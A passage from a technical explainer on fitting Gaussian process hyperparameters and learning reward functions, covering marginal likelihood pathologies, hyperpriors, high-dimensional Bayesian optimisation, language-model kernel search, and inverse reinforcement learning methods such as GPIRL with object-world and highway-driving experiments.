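| 1 | 0.23 | −2.54 | −4.15 | −0.62 | −2.23 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −8.51 | −9.59 | −0.53 | −1.61 |
| 10 | 2.31 | −200.50 | −200.03 | −0.50 | −0.03 |

When cells 0 and 1 have opposite rewards, 1 and −1, the marginal likelihood is higher for the shorter length scale. With ℓ = 1, the model predicts 0.61 for cell 1 after seeing the reward at cell 0, and the actual −1 is two standard deviations away. With ℓ = 0.5, it predicts 0.14 with a larger standard deviation, and −1 is only 1.1 standard deviations away. The log marginal likelihood is 1.16 higher with ℓ = 0.5, which makes the observed rewards about 3.2 times as probable, but this is weak evidence for the shorter length scale.

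The total keeps rising as ℓ shrinks below 0.5, towards −2.84 at ℓ = 0, where the rewards in the two cells are independent. The total is also −2.84 if the true reward is 0 everywhere and both readings are noise with variance 1. Optimisation therefore can't decide between a jagged reward function and a noisy sensor here, though a second visit to cell 0 probably could.

Equal rewards push the estimated length scale upward instead. The data-fit term levels off at −0.5 while the complexity term grows like log ℓ, so every tenfold increase in the length scale adds about 2.3 to the log marginal likelihood. It reaches 2.27 at ℓ = 100 (a log density can be positive) and keeps rising, so it has no maximum. In the limit, after two observations, the model predicts a reward of 1 for every cell in the corridor with no uncertainty.

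When two rewards are nearly equal, a best length scale exists, but it is very sensitive to small changes in the rewards. It is 1.9 for rewards of 1 and 0.5, about 10 for 1 and 0.9, and about 100 for 1 and 0.99. A person rating the cells could easily give either 0.9 or 0.99 as the second reward, yet the choice greatly changes the fitted model's prediction at cell 5. With 0.9, the model predicts 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and with 0.99 it predicts 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.0014.

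### A proof that the problem is general

Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, prove that this also happens with more than two cells. For Matérn kernels, if two or more noise-free observations all differ from the prior mean by the same constant, the length scale with the highest marginal likelihood is infinite and the predicted variance is zero everywhere. If the differences are not all equal, the estimated length scale is finite. A separate theorem covers the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, which includes the corridor.

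"Ill-posed" here means that a small change in the data can produce a disproportionate change in the predictions, as it did at cell 5. Estimating the signal variance or the prior mean at the same time does not help.

Designers of reward functions often produce constant data. For example, a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, fitted without noise to the reward of −1 per step in Sutton and Barto's maze, would predict with certainty that the reward is −1 everywhere, including at the exit the robot has not found yet.

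Assuming some observation noise keeps the predicted variance above zero, but the model then no longer reproduces the observed rewards exactly. The estimated length scale can still become infinite, because with enough assumed noise a flat function can account for rewards that vary. Karvonen and Oates found that this happened in a numerical test with three observations whose rewards were not constant.

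The same divergence can be useful when there are several features. If the observed states form a grid and the reward does not change along one feature, the estimated length scale for that feature goes to infinity under a product of Matérn kernels. Karvonen and Oates regard this result as partial theoretical support for automatic relevance determination.

### Choosing values by hand or from distances

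A designer who knows the problem can fix the hyperparameters before collecting any data. With a squared exponential kernel, the reward in the corridor turns from negative to positive about every 2πℓ cells. If this should happen about every 25 cells, ℓ should be about 4. If nearly all rewards should lie between −10 and 10, a standard deviation of 5 is reasonable, which makes v = 25. The designer can estimate the noise variance σ² by having somebody rate the same states twice, since the variance of the difference between the two ratings is 2σ².

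Fixed hyperparameters require no computation to fit and cannot drift toward zero or infinity, but they also cannot improve with data. If the true length scale is much shorter than the designer thought, the model's predictions between observations will be wrong and its error bars too narrow, which can be dangerous if an agent relies on them to stay safe.

The median-distance heuristic sets the length scale ℓ from the states alone. In its simplest form, ℓ is the median distance between pairs of observed states, which gives a pair at that distance a correlation of 0.61 under a squared exponential kernel. *Scalable Derivative Gaussian Processes via Exact Gradient Reduction* (2026) uses a variant that chooses ℓ to give the correlation at the median distance a set value. This is meant to allow fair comparisons between problems with different numbers of features, since with a fixed length scale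 the prior correlations would shrink as features are added.

The median heuristic needs only the n(n − 1)/2 pairwise distances, but it ignores the rewards. If an agent has visited all 100 cells of a corridor, the median distance is 30 cells. Neighbouring cells then have a correlation of 0.999, whether the floor is level or full of pits. Irrelevant features also inflate the distances. The heuristic therefore gives an optimiser a decent starting value, but it is risky to use that value without further fitting.

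### Cross-validation

Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, lists cross-validation beside the marginal likelihood as a criterion for choosing a model. In the leave-one-out version, the analyst predicts each observed reward from all the others and adds up the log densities:

Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | all the other observations)

Leave-one-out cross-validation tests how well each data point is predicted from all the others, whereas the marginal likelihood also scores predictions made from very little data. All n predictions can be computed using the inverse of the covariance matrix C, without n separate fits, so the method takes about as much computation as the marginal likelihood. Karvonen and Oates cite earlier work in which cross-validation was more robust when the model was wrong.

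It does no better with two cells. For rewards of 1 and −1, the score is −3.13 at ℓ = 0.5 and −5.46 at ℓ = 1, so ℓ = 0.5 again scores higher. For two equal rewards, the score again rises without limit, and Karvonen and Oates prove the corresponding result for any number of constant observations under a Matérn kernel. Some analysts minimise the squared prediction errors instead. Without noise, that criterion cannot set the signal variance v, because v cancels out of the mean.

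Testing hyperparameters by leaving out one reading at a time can also mislead when an agent logs a reward at every step. The readings just before and after the missing one come from nearly the same place, so the missing reward is easy to predict. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict rewards in parts of the maze the agent has never entered.

### Adding a prior, or averaging over the possibilities

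A third remedy is to put a prior, often called a hyperprior, on the hyperparameters. The analyst adds its log density to the log marginal likelihood and maximises the sum, which gives the most probable setting (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate). This adds almost no computation. Karvonen and Oates prove that, under a Matérn kernel, a hyperprior on the length scale keeps the estimate finite for any data if the hyperprior's density falls fast enough as the length scale grows. Methods that learn rewards from demonstrations also use hyperpriors.

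With few data, however, the hyperprior determines the estimated length scale. For the two equal rewards, suppose log ℓ has a standard normal prior. The most probable value of ℓ is then about 0.8, but the most probable value of log ℓ corresponds to a length scale of about 2.6. The beliefs and data are the same in both calculations, and the estimates differ only because one maximizes the density of ℓ and the other the density of log ℓ.

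A bad hyperprior can also keep biasing estimates after a lot of data. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, drew test functions with a true length scale of 1 and fitted them under a hyperprior that peaked at 1/3 and was for years the default in the software library BoTorch. With 50 features, the estimates were still at the peak after 1,000 observations. Maximum likelihood estimates without a hyperprior were not pulled towards 1/3, but they varied much more from one sample to the next.

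Averaging predictions over the possible settings avoids choosing just one. Suppose ℓ = 0.5 and ℓ = 1 are equally likely beforehand and the rewards are 1 and −1. The likelihoods then give the two length scales weights of 0.76 and 0.24. For cell 2, the shorter length scale predicts −0.16 with variance 0.98, and the longer one predicts −1.20 with variance 0.55. The weighted mean is −0.40. The overall variance is 1.07, larger than either, because 0.20 of it comes from the difference between the two predictions. A single estimate of the length scale would leave out this uncertainty.

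With several continuous hyperparameters, the analyst draws many settings at random in proportion to their posterior probability. One way to do this is slice sampling, which Columbia University's slides list along with approximate integration. Each step requires at least one new factorisation, and sampling usually takes many steps. A hyperprior is still necessary. For two equal rewards, the likelihood grows in proportion to ℓ, so the average over settings would not exist under a flat prior.

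SAASBO, a method for problems with many features, samples its hyperparameters, using a hyperprior under which most features are irrelevant. *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that replacing the sampling with a MAP estimate often makes the results much worse. But SAASBO is so slow that Papenmeier and colleagues stopped its runs after 72 hours.

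### Default length scales with many features

Most of the recent evidence on defaults comes from Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best input to a function in as few evaluations as possible. It fits a Gaussian process to the evaluations so far, uses the predictions to choose a promising input, evaluates the function there and repeats. Several benchmarks involve simulated robots, but they don't test reward learning, which estimates the reward of a state. Their inputs are the parameters of a policy, and the output is the total reward that the policy earns.

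Until 2024, many researchers believed that a standard Gaussian process fails beyond about 20 features, mainly because points get farther apart as features are added. The expected squared distance between two random points in a D-dimensional unit cube is D/6. With six features and a length scale of ℓ = 0.5, a squared exponential kernel gives two points at this distance a correlation of 0.14. With 100 features, the correlation is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so their rewards are practically independent under the prior.

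Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, proposed a simple correction, letting the length scales grow with √D. They gave each length scale a log-normal hyperprior that peaks at about 0.2√D. The peak is at 0.5 for six features, 2 for 100 and 16 for 6,392, which keeps the correlation at the typical distance at 0.14. They used MAP estimates, so individual length scales could still move away from the peak, and fixed the signal variance v at 1 after standardising the outputs. If v is estimated instead, its best value for a given correlation matrix R is yᵀR⁻¹y/n. An optimiser that keeps choosing similar points can drive this value down, which makes the next choice even more similar.

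They tested the method on five large tasks with 124 to 6,392 inputs, repeating each 20 times. It beat all the specialised methods on three, including the largest, a simulated humanoid. SAASBO did better on a car-design task with 124 inputs. On a simulated four-legged robot with 888 inputs, another method did better, helped by starting points near the centre of the search space. Identifying the important inputs was not the main reason the method succeeded. On a 388-input task, earlier work had identified three inputs as especially important, but the fitted length scales still did not consistently identify them after 250 evaluations.

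Xu and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion, but traced much of the failure to the optimiser. Fitting usually starts from a fixed length scale such as 0.5 or 1. With many features, all correlations at that starting value are so close to zero that the slope of the marginal likelihood falls below numerical precision, and the optimiser never changes the length scale. For a starting value of 0.5, they calculated that the probability of this happening to a random pair of points exceeds 99% from 205 features with the squared exponential kernel, and from 1,040 with the Matérn 5/2. In tests with 500 training points, fitting broke down at 200 features with the squared exponential kernel and 400 with the Matérn 5/2. Starting from a longer length scale largely fixed the problem for the squared exponential kernel, without any hyperprior.

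Papenmeier and colleagues confirmed the explanation. They used plain maximum likelihood with length scales starting at √D/10, and added a search step that tries small changes to the best points so far. This performed about as well as the scaled hyperprior, which was by then BoTorch's default. It was better on two of four tasks and slightly worse on the other two. They also gave reasons to interpret such scores cautiously. With around 1,000 input variables, good results seemed to come from searching near the best known point rather than from an accurate model, and two popular benchmarks have a simple structure that favours long length scales.

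Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) strengthened that doubt in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*. They mapped the inputs onto a sphere and used a linear kernel, which can represent only very simple functions. This kernel matched the best methods at optimisation on tasks with 60 to 6,392 inputs. But the squared exponential kernel generally predicted better when they trained the models on 400 evenly spread points and tested them on 100 others.

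The optimisation scores are poor evidence that scaling the length scale with √D will give accurate rewards. An optimiser succeeds if it finds one excellent input, even if its model is wrong nearly everywhere else, whereas a learned reward function has to be roughly right in every state the agent might reach. The argument about distances also applies to reward learning, because it depends only on the kernel and the features. If the features of the observed states don't fill a cube evenly, the actual distances between them are a better guide than √D. The median-distance heuristic uses those distances, and for random points in a cube it also grows with √D.

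Later work has refined the rule for optimisers that search only a small box around the best point so far, where distances are shorter. *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) derives a length scale proportional to the side of the box times √D, and reports better results on synthetic functions with 50 and 100 inputs and on a 60-input route-planning task.

### When the data cannot separate the features

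The data often cannot determine a separate length scale for each feature, as Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026) show in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*. For the usual kernels, the marginal likelihood depends on the length scales only through the scaled distances between pairs of observed states. With n observations there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If there are more features than pairs, some changes to the length scales leave every distance, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. Ten observations give 45 pairs, so this is certain to happen with 46 or more features.

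It already happens in the corridor when each cell has a position and a brightness. Suppose the reward is 1 at position 0 with brightness 0, and −1 at position 1 with brightness 1. There is one pair and there are two length scales. These three settings fit the rewards equally well, but they disagree about a dark cell at position 1:

| Length scale for position | Length scale for brightness | Predicted reward at position 1, brightness 0 |
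|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | −1 |
| √2 | √2 | 0 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 |

Position and brightness changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the rewards which of them mattered. A hyperprior will select one setting, but that choice comes from the hyperprior, not the rewards. Equal length scales at least give a cautious prediction here.

Tang and colleagues compared separate length scales with a single shared one, both with hyperpriors scaled to the number of features. One of their tests measured prediction directly, so it is more relevant to reward functions than the optimisation results, although it used synthetic functions. The functions' true length scales differed between features, so no single length scale could match them all. The shared one still gave better probabilistic predictions for unseen points at every number of features and every training size they reported. The gap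 generally narrowed with more data.

In optimisation with 100 inputs, a shared length scale also performed better than separate ones when the true length scales differed moderately. It performed worse in the most extreme test, where they could differ by a factor of up to 199. Results on six practical tasks were mixed, with the shared length scale clearly better on two simulated robots and slightly worse on one machine-learning task. A designer with few ratings and many features on comparable scales should probably start with one length scale and add others only when there are enough data to estimate them.

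### Letting a language model propose the kernel

All these methods assume somebody has already chosen the kernel, but a program can also search through sums and products of kernels. An earlier method by Duvenaud and others greedily extends the best combination found so far, one step at a time. *Adaptive Kernel Design for Bayesian Optimization Is a Piece of CAKE* (Suwandi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to propose combinations.

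CAKE starts with six basic kernels: squared exponential, periodic, linear, rational quadratic (a mixture of squared exponentials with different length scales), Matérn 3/2 and Matérn 5/2. In each round, the language model receives the observations so far and five pairs of kernels with their scores, and combines each pair by addition or multiplication. With a probability of 70%, it also replaces one part of the best kernel. The program fits the hyperparameters of the new kernels, scores them and keeps the best ten.

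CAKE scores each kernel with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra hyperparameters. The BIC roughly approximates the marginal likelihood of the whole kernel. To choose the next input, CAKE finds the input where each kernel predicts the most improvement and multiplies that improvement by a weight based on the kernel's score. It then picks the input with the highest product.

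Suwandi and colleagues ran it on 60 tasks that involved tuning five kinds of machine-learning model on 12 data sets, with 100 evaluations per run and 20 random seeds. They report the highest average accuracy for all five kinds of model. To find out which parts mattered, they ranked seven variants on the same tasks, where 1 is the best possible rank:

| Variant | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Full CAKE | 1.04 |
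| Language model, kernel chosen by predicted improvement only | 2.40 |
| Genetic algorithm without a language model | 2.70 |
| Language model, kernel chosen by BIC only | 3.02 |
| Greedy kernel search with CAKE's selection rule | 3.12 |
| Switching between fixed kernels with CAKE's selection rule | 4.60 |
| Random combinations | 6.80 |

When BIC alone chose the kernel, the language model ranked slightly behind the ordinary genetic algorithm, so much of CAKE's lead depends on combining the model's proposals with the selection rule. In a separate comparison, though, the language model's edits raised kernel scores faster than the genetic algorithm's did.

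CAKE also earned the highest average rewards in two control tasks, robot pushing with 14 parameters and a lunar lander with 12. On the lander, only CAKE and one other method reached the target of 200 points. In a simulated design problem for photonic chips, CAKE needed fewer than 40 of the 250 trials to find a much better design than its competitors. These are optimisation results too. Even in the lander task, the kernel compares controller settings, not states the lander might be in.

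Searching over kernels leaves more to determine from a small data set. A constant kernel, a kernel with a very long length scale and a periodic kernel with a period of one cell all fit two equal rewards perfectly. The first two predict the same reward half a cell further on, while the periodic kernel may predict a quite different one.

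## Learning rewards from demonstrations in object world and highway driving

Demonstrating a task is often easier than rating it. A driver can show how to pass a police car without being able to say how many points each position on the road is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such demonstrations to infer a reward function that the demonstrator could have been pursuing. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) introduces GPIRL, a method that puts a Gaussian process prior on that function. Because demonstrations contain states and actions but no rewards, the regression formulas do not apply directly, and the method also needs a likelihood model that links hidden rewards to visible actions.

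### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the central difficulty as degeneracy, their term for the fact that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

More data would not solve this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an observer who has watched a slightly random demonstrator for so long that the probability π(a|s) of every action in every state is known exactly. If the demonstrator's randomness is fixed at a level of 1, then for any function h of the states, the reward

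r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + h(s) − γ · E[h(s′)]

produces exactly the observed behaviour, where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the possible next states. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free.

In the corridor, for example, suppose γ = 0.9 and we raise h at cell 5 by 1. The reward for every action taken in cell 5 rises by 1, and the reward for every action that leads into cell 5 falls by 0.9. Somebody who enters the cell loses 0.9 and gains 1 a step later, which is worth 0.9 at the time of entry. The loss and gain cancel, so the person has no reason to behave differently. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that demonstrations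 also leave rewards undetermined in situations the demonstrator never reaches.

Several approaches can narrow down the candidate reward functions. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same demonstrator in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) imposes a normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one anchor action in each state. GPIRL treats the reward as a function of the state's features alone and uses the prior to choose among the functions that remain.

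The first assumption removes much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a complete policy determines a reward that does not depend on the action. But real demonstrations are far from a complete policy. Sixteen paths of eight steps contain 128 actions, while a 32 by 32 grid with five actions per cell has 5,120 state-action pairs, so for most cells the reward has to come from the prior.

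### The probability of an action

GPIRL uses the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of the sum of its rewards. Two paths with equal sums are equally likely, and a path whose sum is higher by 1 is 2.7 times as likely. To get the probabilities of single actions, one solves these equations:

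Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is a smoothed version of the highest value available there. If two actions differ in value by 0.1, the demonstrator picks the better one 52% of the time. If they differ by 3, the demonstrator picks it 95% of the time. In this model, the demonstrator can therefore make mistakes, but makes fewer of them when they would lose more value.

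Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with a reward that was linear in 22 features of the road. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted routes shared an average of 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72% for a method that predicted the fastest route. But the model uses one level of randomness for the whole map. Bui, Mai and Jaillet point out in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that taxi drivers may choose more carefully in some districts than in others. They let the randomness vary with the state and built a version of GPIRL that learns it together with the reward.

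In the corridor, a person starts at cell 1 and steps to cell 0 or cell 2, where the walk ends. Without discounting, the probability of a step to the right is 1/(1 + exp(−δ)), where δ = r(2) − r(0). The prior is the usual one, with mean 0, ℓ = 1 and v = 1. The table gives the most probable rewards when this prior is combined with the likelihood.

| Steps observed | δ from the likelihood alone | δ with the prior | Predicted reward at cell 3 |
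|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right | Infinite | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 10 right | Infinite | 2.02 | 0.70 |
| 7 right, 3 left | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

If the person always steps right, the likelihood keeps rising with δ, because a larger difference makes the observed choice more probable. The prior keeps the estimate of δ from growing without limit, since very large differences are improbable under it. The prior also determines the overall level of the rewards. After one step to the right, the likelihood is the same for rewards of −0.30 and 0.30 as for rewards of 99.70 and 100.30, but a prior with mean 0 makes the first pair far more probable. The prior also lets us estimate the reward of cell 3, which nobody has visited.

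### Fitting the rewards and the kernel together

GPIRL represents the reward function by its values at a limited set of inducing points. Let u be the list of rewards at these points, K the matrix of covariances among them and c(s) the list of covariances between state s and each of them. The reward at any state is the posterior mean that would result if somebody had observed u without noise:

r(s) = c(s)ᵀ K⁻¹ u

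The kernel is a squared exponential with automatic relevance determination (ARD). Its formula has a weight Λₖ = 1/ℓₖ² for each feature k in place of a length scale, so an irrelevant feature has a weight of 0. Nobody has observed u, so the algorithm has to find it along with the signal variance and the weights. It maximises

log P(demonstrations | r) − ½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log |K| + log P(v, Λ)

plus a constant. The middle terms have the form of the log marginal likelihood, with u in place of the observed rewards, and the last term is a hyperprior.

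Each round of the optimisation starts from a guess at u, v and Λ. The program calculates the reward of every state, solves the equations for V and Q, and adds up the log probabilities of the demonstrated actions. It then adds the prior terms, finds the direction in which the total rises, and adjusts u, v and Λ together.

The formula for r(s) is an approximation. Rewards away from the inducing points are still uncertain when u is known, so an exact calculation would average the likelihood over all reward functions that pass through u, and that average has no closed form. Levine and colleagues instead set the remaining variance to zero, which makes the reward equal to the posterior mean and is exact if every state is an inducing point. They argue that a user who applies the learned reward to a new environment would use the posterior mean anyway.

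Using every state as an inducing point would be too slow in large environments, because each round has to invert K. With a small set of inducing points, the work grows linearly with the number of states. Two well-placed points are in principle enough for a reward function with two constant regions, but the regions aren't known in advance, so the program uses all the states on the demonstrated paths and adds random ones until the set reaches a chosen size.

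### Why the fit can run away

In the corridor, the marginal likelihood kept rising with the length scale because the two observed rewards happened to be equal. In GPIRL, the optimiser can adjust the rewards u, so it can make them equal itself.

With 128 inducing points, dividing the signal variance by 100 and every reward in u by 10 leaves uᵀK⁻¹u unchanged but raises −½ log |K| by 64 · log 100, or 295. The optimiser can repeat this step indefinitely. As it does, the rewards approach zero, and the model approaches a demonstrator who picks each of the five actions with probability 1/5. The log probability of 128 demonstrated actions is then −206. Even if the original rewards had predicted every action with certainty, this log probability would fall by only 206 in total, which is less than the gain from the first step.

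Shrinking the feature weights has a similar effect. As all the weights approach zero, the inducing points become indistinguishable under the kernel, so the determinant of K approaches zero and its negative logarithm grows without limit. On a poster about the method, Levine and colleagues explain that ordinary regression usually avoids this problem. Its rewards are fixed data, so a kernel that shrinks too far no longer fits them, and measurement noise keeps the matrix from becoming singular.

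GPIRL has three safeguards. One is to assume noise in the positions of the inducing points. Noise in the rewards would make little sense, because u is meant to be the true reward. If each feature has noise with variance σ², the expected squared difference between two points grows by 2σ² per feature, and the covariance between different points becomes

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = v · exp( −½ Σₖ Λₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² − σ² Σₖ Λₖ )

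Levine and colleagues fix 2σ² at 0.01. With a single feature of weight 1, two inducing points with identical features then have a correlation of 0.995 instead of 1, so neither is completely redundant. But this fails if all the weights go to zero, and it doesn't stop the signal variance from shrinking.

The hyperprior therefore includes a penalty of half the sum of the squared entries of K⁻¹. For two neighbouring cells with v = 1 and a correlation of 0.61, the penalty is 3.4. If their correlation rises to 0.995, the penalty rises to about 20,000, while the gain from the determinant term is only about 2. Dividing v by 100 multiplies the penalty by 10,000. Levine and colleagues describe it as a penalty on partial correlations, meaning correlations between two points after accounting for all the others. Unlike partial correlations in the usual sense, which lie between −1 and 1, the entries of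 K⁻¹ also depend on the scale of the rewards, and this keeps the signal variance away from zero.

The remaining safeguard is a penalty of Σₖ log(Λₖ + 1), which favours a few large weights over many small ones. The penalty is 1.39 for two features with weights of 1 each and 1.10 for one feature with a weight of 2. The designer chose σ² and the form of the penalties, and the demonstrations determine the signal variance and the feature weights within those limits.

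### A kernel for rewards with sharp edges

A squared exponential kernel predicted a reward of 3.68 on the safe side of the cliff in the corridor, because it could not represent a reward that stays flat and then drops suddenly. Many natural reward functions have this shape. For example, being three cars behind a police car may be as good as being ten behind, while being one behind is much worse.

For such cases, GPIRL passes each feature through an S-shaped function before applying the kernel:

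w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/q))

Here m is the location of the edge and q is its width. The curve is almost flat far from m, so states there have nearly identical warped features and must have similar rewards. It is steep near m, where it enlarges small differences.

This works well on the cliff with m = 2.5, q = 0.1 and a length scale of 0.5 on the warped axis. After visits to cells 2 and 3, with rewards of 0 and −10, the predictions for cells 1 and 4 are 0.04 and −10.00, leaving out the position noise. But if cell 3 is only a narrow pit, the prediction for cell 4 is even less accurate than before, because all cells to the right of the edge now count as similar.

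I gave the kernel the right edge in this example, but GPIRL has to find it.

The parameters m and q of every feature must also be optimised, each with its own hyperprior. This makes the search harder because, when q is small, moving m slightly has almost no effect on the fit. An optimiser that starts with the edge in the wrong place therefore gets little information about which way to move it. Levine and colleagues restart the search a few times from random values to deal with this.

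### Object world

Object world is a square grid with coloured objects scattered at random. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay where it is, and each action has a 30% chance of sending it in a different random direction. The true reward depends on two outer colours:

| | Within 2 cells of outer colour 2 | Farther from outer colour 2 |
|---|---|---|
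| Within 3 cells of outer colour 1 | Positive | Negative |
| Farther from outer colour 1 | Zero | Zero |

No weighted sum of "near colour 1" and "near colour 2" can reproduce this table. Being near colour 2 adds no reward on its own, so a linear model must give it zero weight, and it then cannot change a negative reward into a positive one.

The features are a cell's distances to the nearest object of each inner and each outer colour, and don't include its coordinates. Two cells at opposite ends of the grid count as similar if they are equally far from the relevant colours, while two adjacent cells can count as quite different. A reward learned on one grid can therefore apply to another. In separate tests, the researchers replaced each distance with 32 yes-or-no features, one for every threshold from 1 to 32 cells. They used the warped kernel only with the continuous distances.

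The algorithms received between 4 and 128 example paths of length 8 on grids of 32 by 32 cells with two colours. The main comparison methods were the linear maximum-entropy method, a variant of it that favours sparse weights, and FIRL, an earlier method by the same three researchers. FIRL can construct nonlinear features, but it assumes the demonstrator acts optimally. Several other methods did worse.

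To score a learned reward, the researchers computed the best policy for it and measured how much of the true reward that policy collected. The score is how far this amount falls short of what the best possible policy would collect, so 0 is perfect. Because the score measures behaviour, a learned reward that is too high or too low overall can still get a perfect score. They scored each reward on the grid where the algorithm had learned it and on four new grids with different object placements, and repeated every test eight times.

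With 16 or more examples, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true reward, including on the new grids. The other methods improved with more examples but still performed worse than GPIRL. The linear methods could not represent the true reward, and did even worse with continuous distances. FIRL learned an overly complicated reward under which the demonstrator's mistakes would have been optimal.

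The researchers then fixed the number of examples at 32 and raised the number of colours from 2 to 12. Twelve colours give 24 distances, or 768 yes-or-no features, and only two of the distances affect the reward. GPIRL maintained its performance, which is good evidence that the learned weights picked out relevant features, because a reward that relied on an irrelevant colour would probably have failed once the objects moved.

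The comparison favoured GPIRL in one respect, because the example paths came from the maximum-entropy policy and so its likelihood model was exactly right. The linear maximum-entropy methods had the same advantage, so comparing GPIRL with them is a fairer test of the Gaussian process than comparing it with FIRL.

### Highway driving

The second environment is a simulated three-lane highway, 64 car lengths long. The other vehicles move at a constant speed, and the agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times that speed. Each vehicle is either a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The features include the agent's speed and lane, and its distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind, ahead and behind, in various lanes.

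The agent was supposed to drive as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the traffic's speed when a police vehicle was two car lengths away or closer. High speed is therefore good in most places but bad near the police, which a linear reward cannot express. A kernel should treat two states as similar only if they match in both speed and distance to the police.

The researchers generated between 2 and 64 synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps each. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the training highway but much better on new ones, so testing only on the training highway would have missed most of the difference. A reward built on the wrong features can produce good driving on one particular stretch of road, where those features happen to coincide with the right ones.

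Levine and colleagues also collected 2 to 16 demonstrations from human driving. GPIRL again came closer to the intended policy than the other methods, and it did about as well as it had with synthetic demonstrations. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the maximum-entropy model describes human mistakes reasonably well. But the human driver was following a prescribed rule. In their description of the accompanying video, they say the expert avoids exceeding speed 2 near police cars. The rule gave them a true reward to compare against, but it makes the result weaker evidence about learning preferences a person has never put into words.

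### What GPIRL leaves out

Levine and colleagues chose both environments to be difficult for linear methods. They expect the linear maximum-entropy method to perform about as well as their own if the designer already has features in which the reward is linear. They also report that the objective has several local maxima and that more complex kernels might make the search even less reliable.

GPIRL does not use the posterior variance when it predicts rewards in a new environment. Levine and colleagues suggest that an agent could use it to avoid states whose rewards are very uncertain, or to ask the expert for more demonstrations there. The usual variance formula would understate the uncertainty, because it would treat the fitted rewards u as measured values. In the corridor, one step to the right gives cell 2 a most probable reward of 0.30. If cell 2 is an inducing point, its variance given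 u is zero, even though a single step by a noisy demonstrator gives very little information about its reward. A proper error bar has to include the uncertainty about u. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) had already shown how to derive a full probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) note in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GPIRL can also become computationally impractical when the reward has many variations, because it then needs many inducing points. They kept the maximum-entropy likelihood but replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, whose prediction time does not depend on the number of demonstrations. The network performed about as well as the best existing methods on established benchmarks, and better on a new one in which the reward depended on complex interactions between features.

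### A separate Gaussian process for each action

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) presents a different method with the same name. The reward depends on the action as well as the state, and each action has its own independent Gaussian process. Learning that it is good to go left at one cell therefore gives no direct information about the reward for going right there. Each process compares states by their features, using a squared exponential kernel with one length scale shared by all features, so the model cannot weight features by relevance as ARD does.

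They treat a demonstration as a set of comparisons. If the expert chose action a in state s, then a was preferable to every other action b there. The probability of each comparison is

Φ( (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and σ is the noise level. If the expert chose different actions on different visits to the same state, the model treats those actions as about equally good. For given hyperparameters, finding the most probable rewards is a convex problem, so there are no false peaks to get stuck on.

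Qiao and Beling set the hyperparameters by maximising an approximate marginal likelihood, which averages over reward functions instead of picking the best one. This avoids the runaway fit in GPIRL, whose objective includes a probability density for u that has no upper limit. The marginal likelihood here is the probability of a set of discrete choices, so it cannot exceed 1.

Qiao and Beling tested the method on small grids with obstacles, where the learner had to reach the same goal as the teacher from new starting points. It succeeded more often than Ng and Russell's linear method, especially with few demonstrations. The learned rewards also made planning faster. On a 30 by 30 grid, finding a policy took 35 seconds, compared with 75 using the linear method's rewards. In another test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They gave the method the expert's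 actions in only half of the states, for example 60 of 120, and the resulting policy needed about as many steps as one based on the true reward. They did not compare their method with that of Levine and colleagues, so these results do not show which treatment of actions works better.

### Continuous motion

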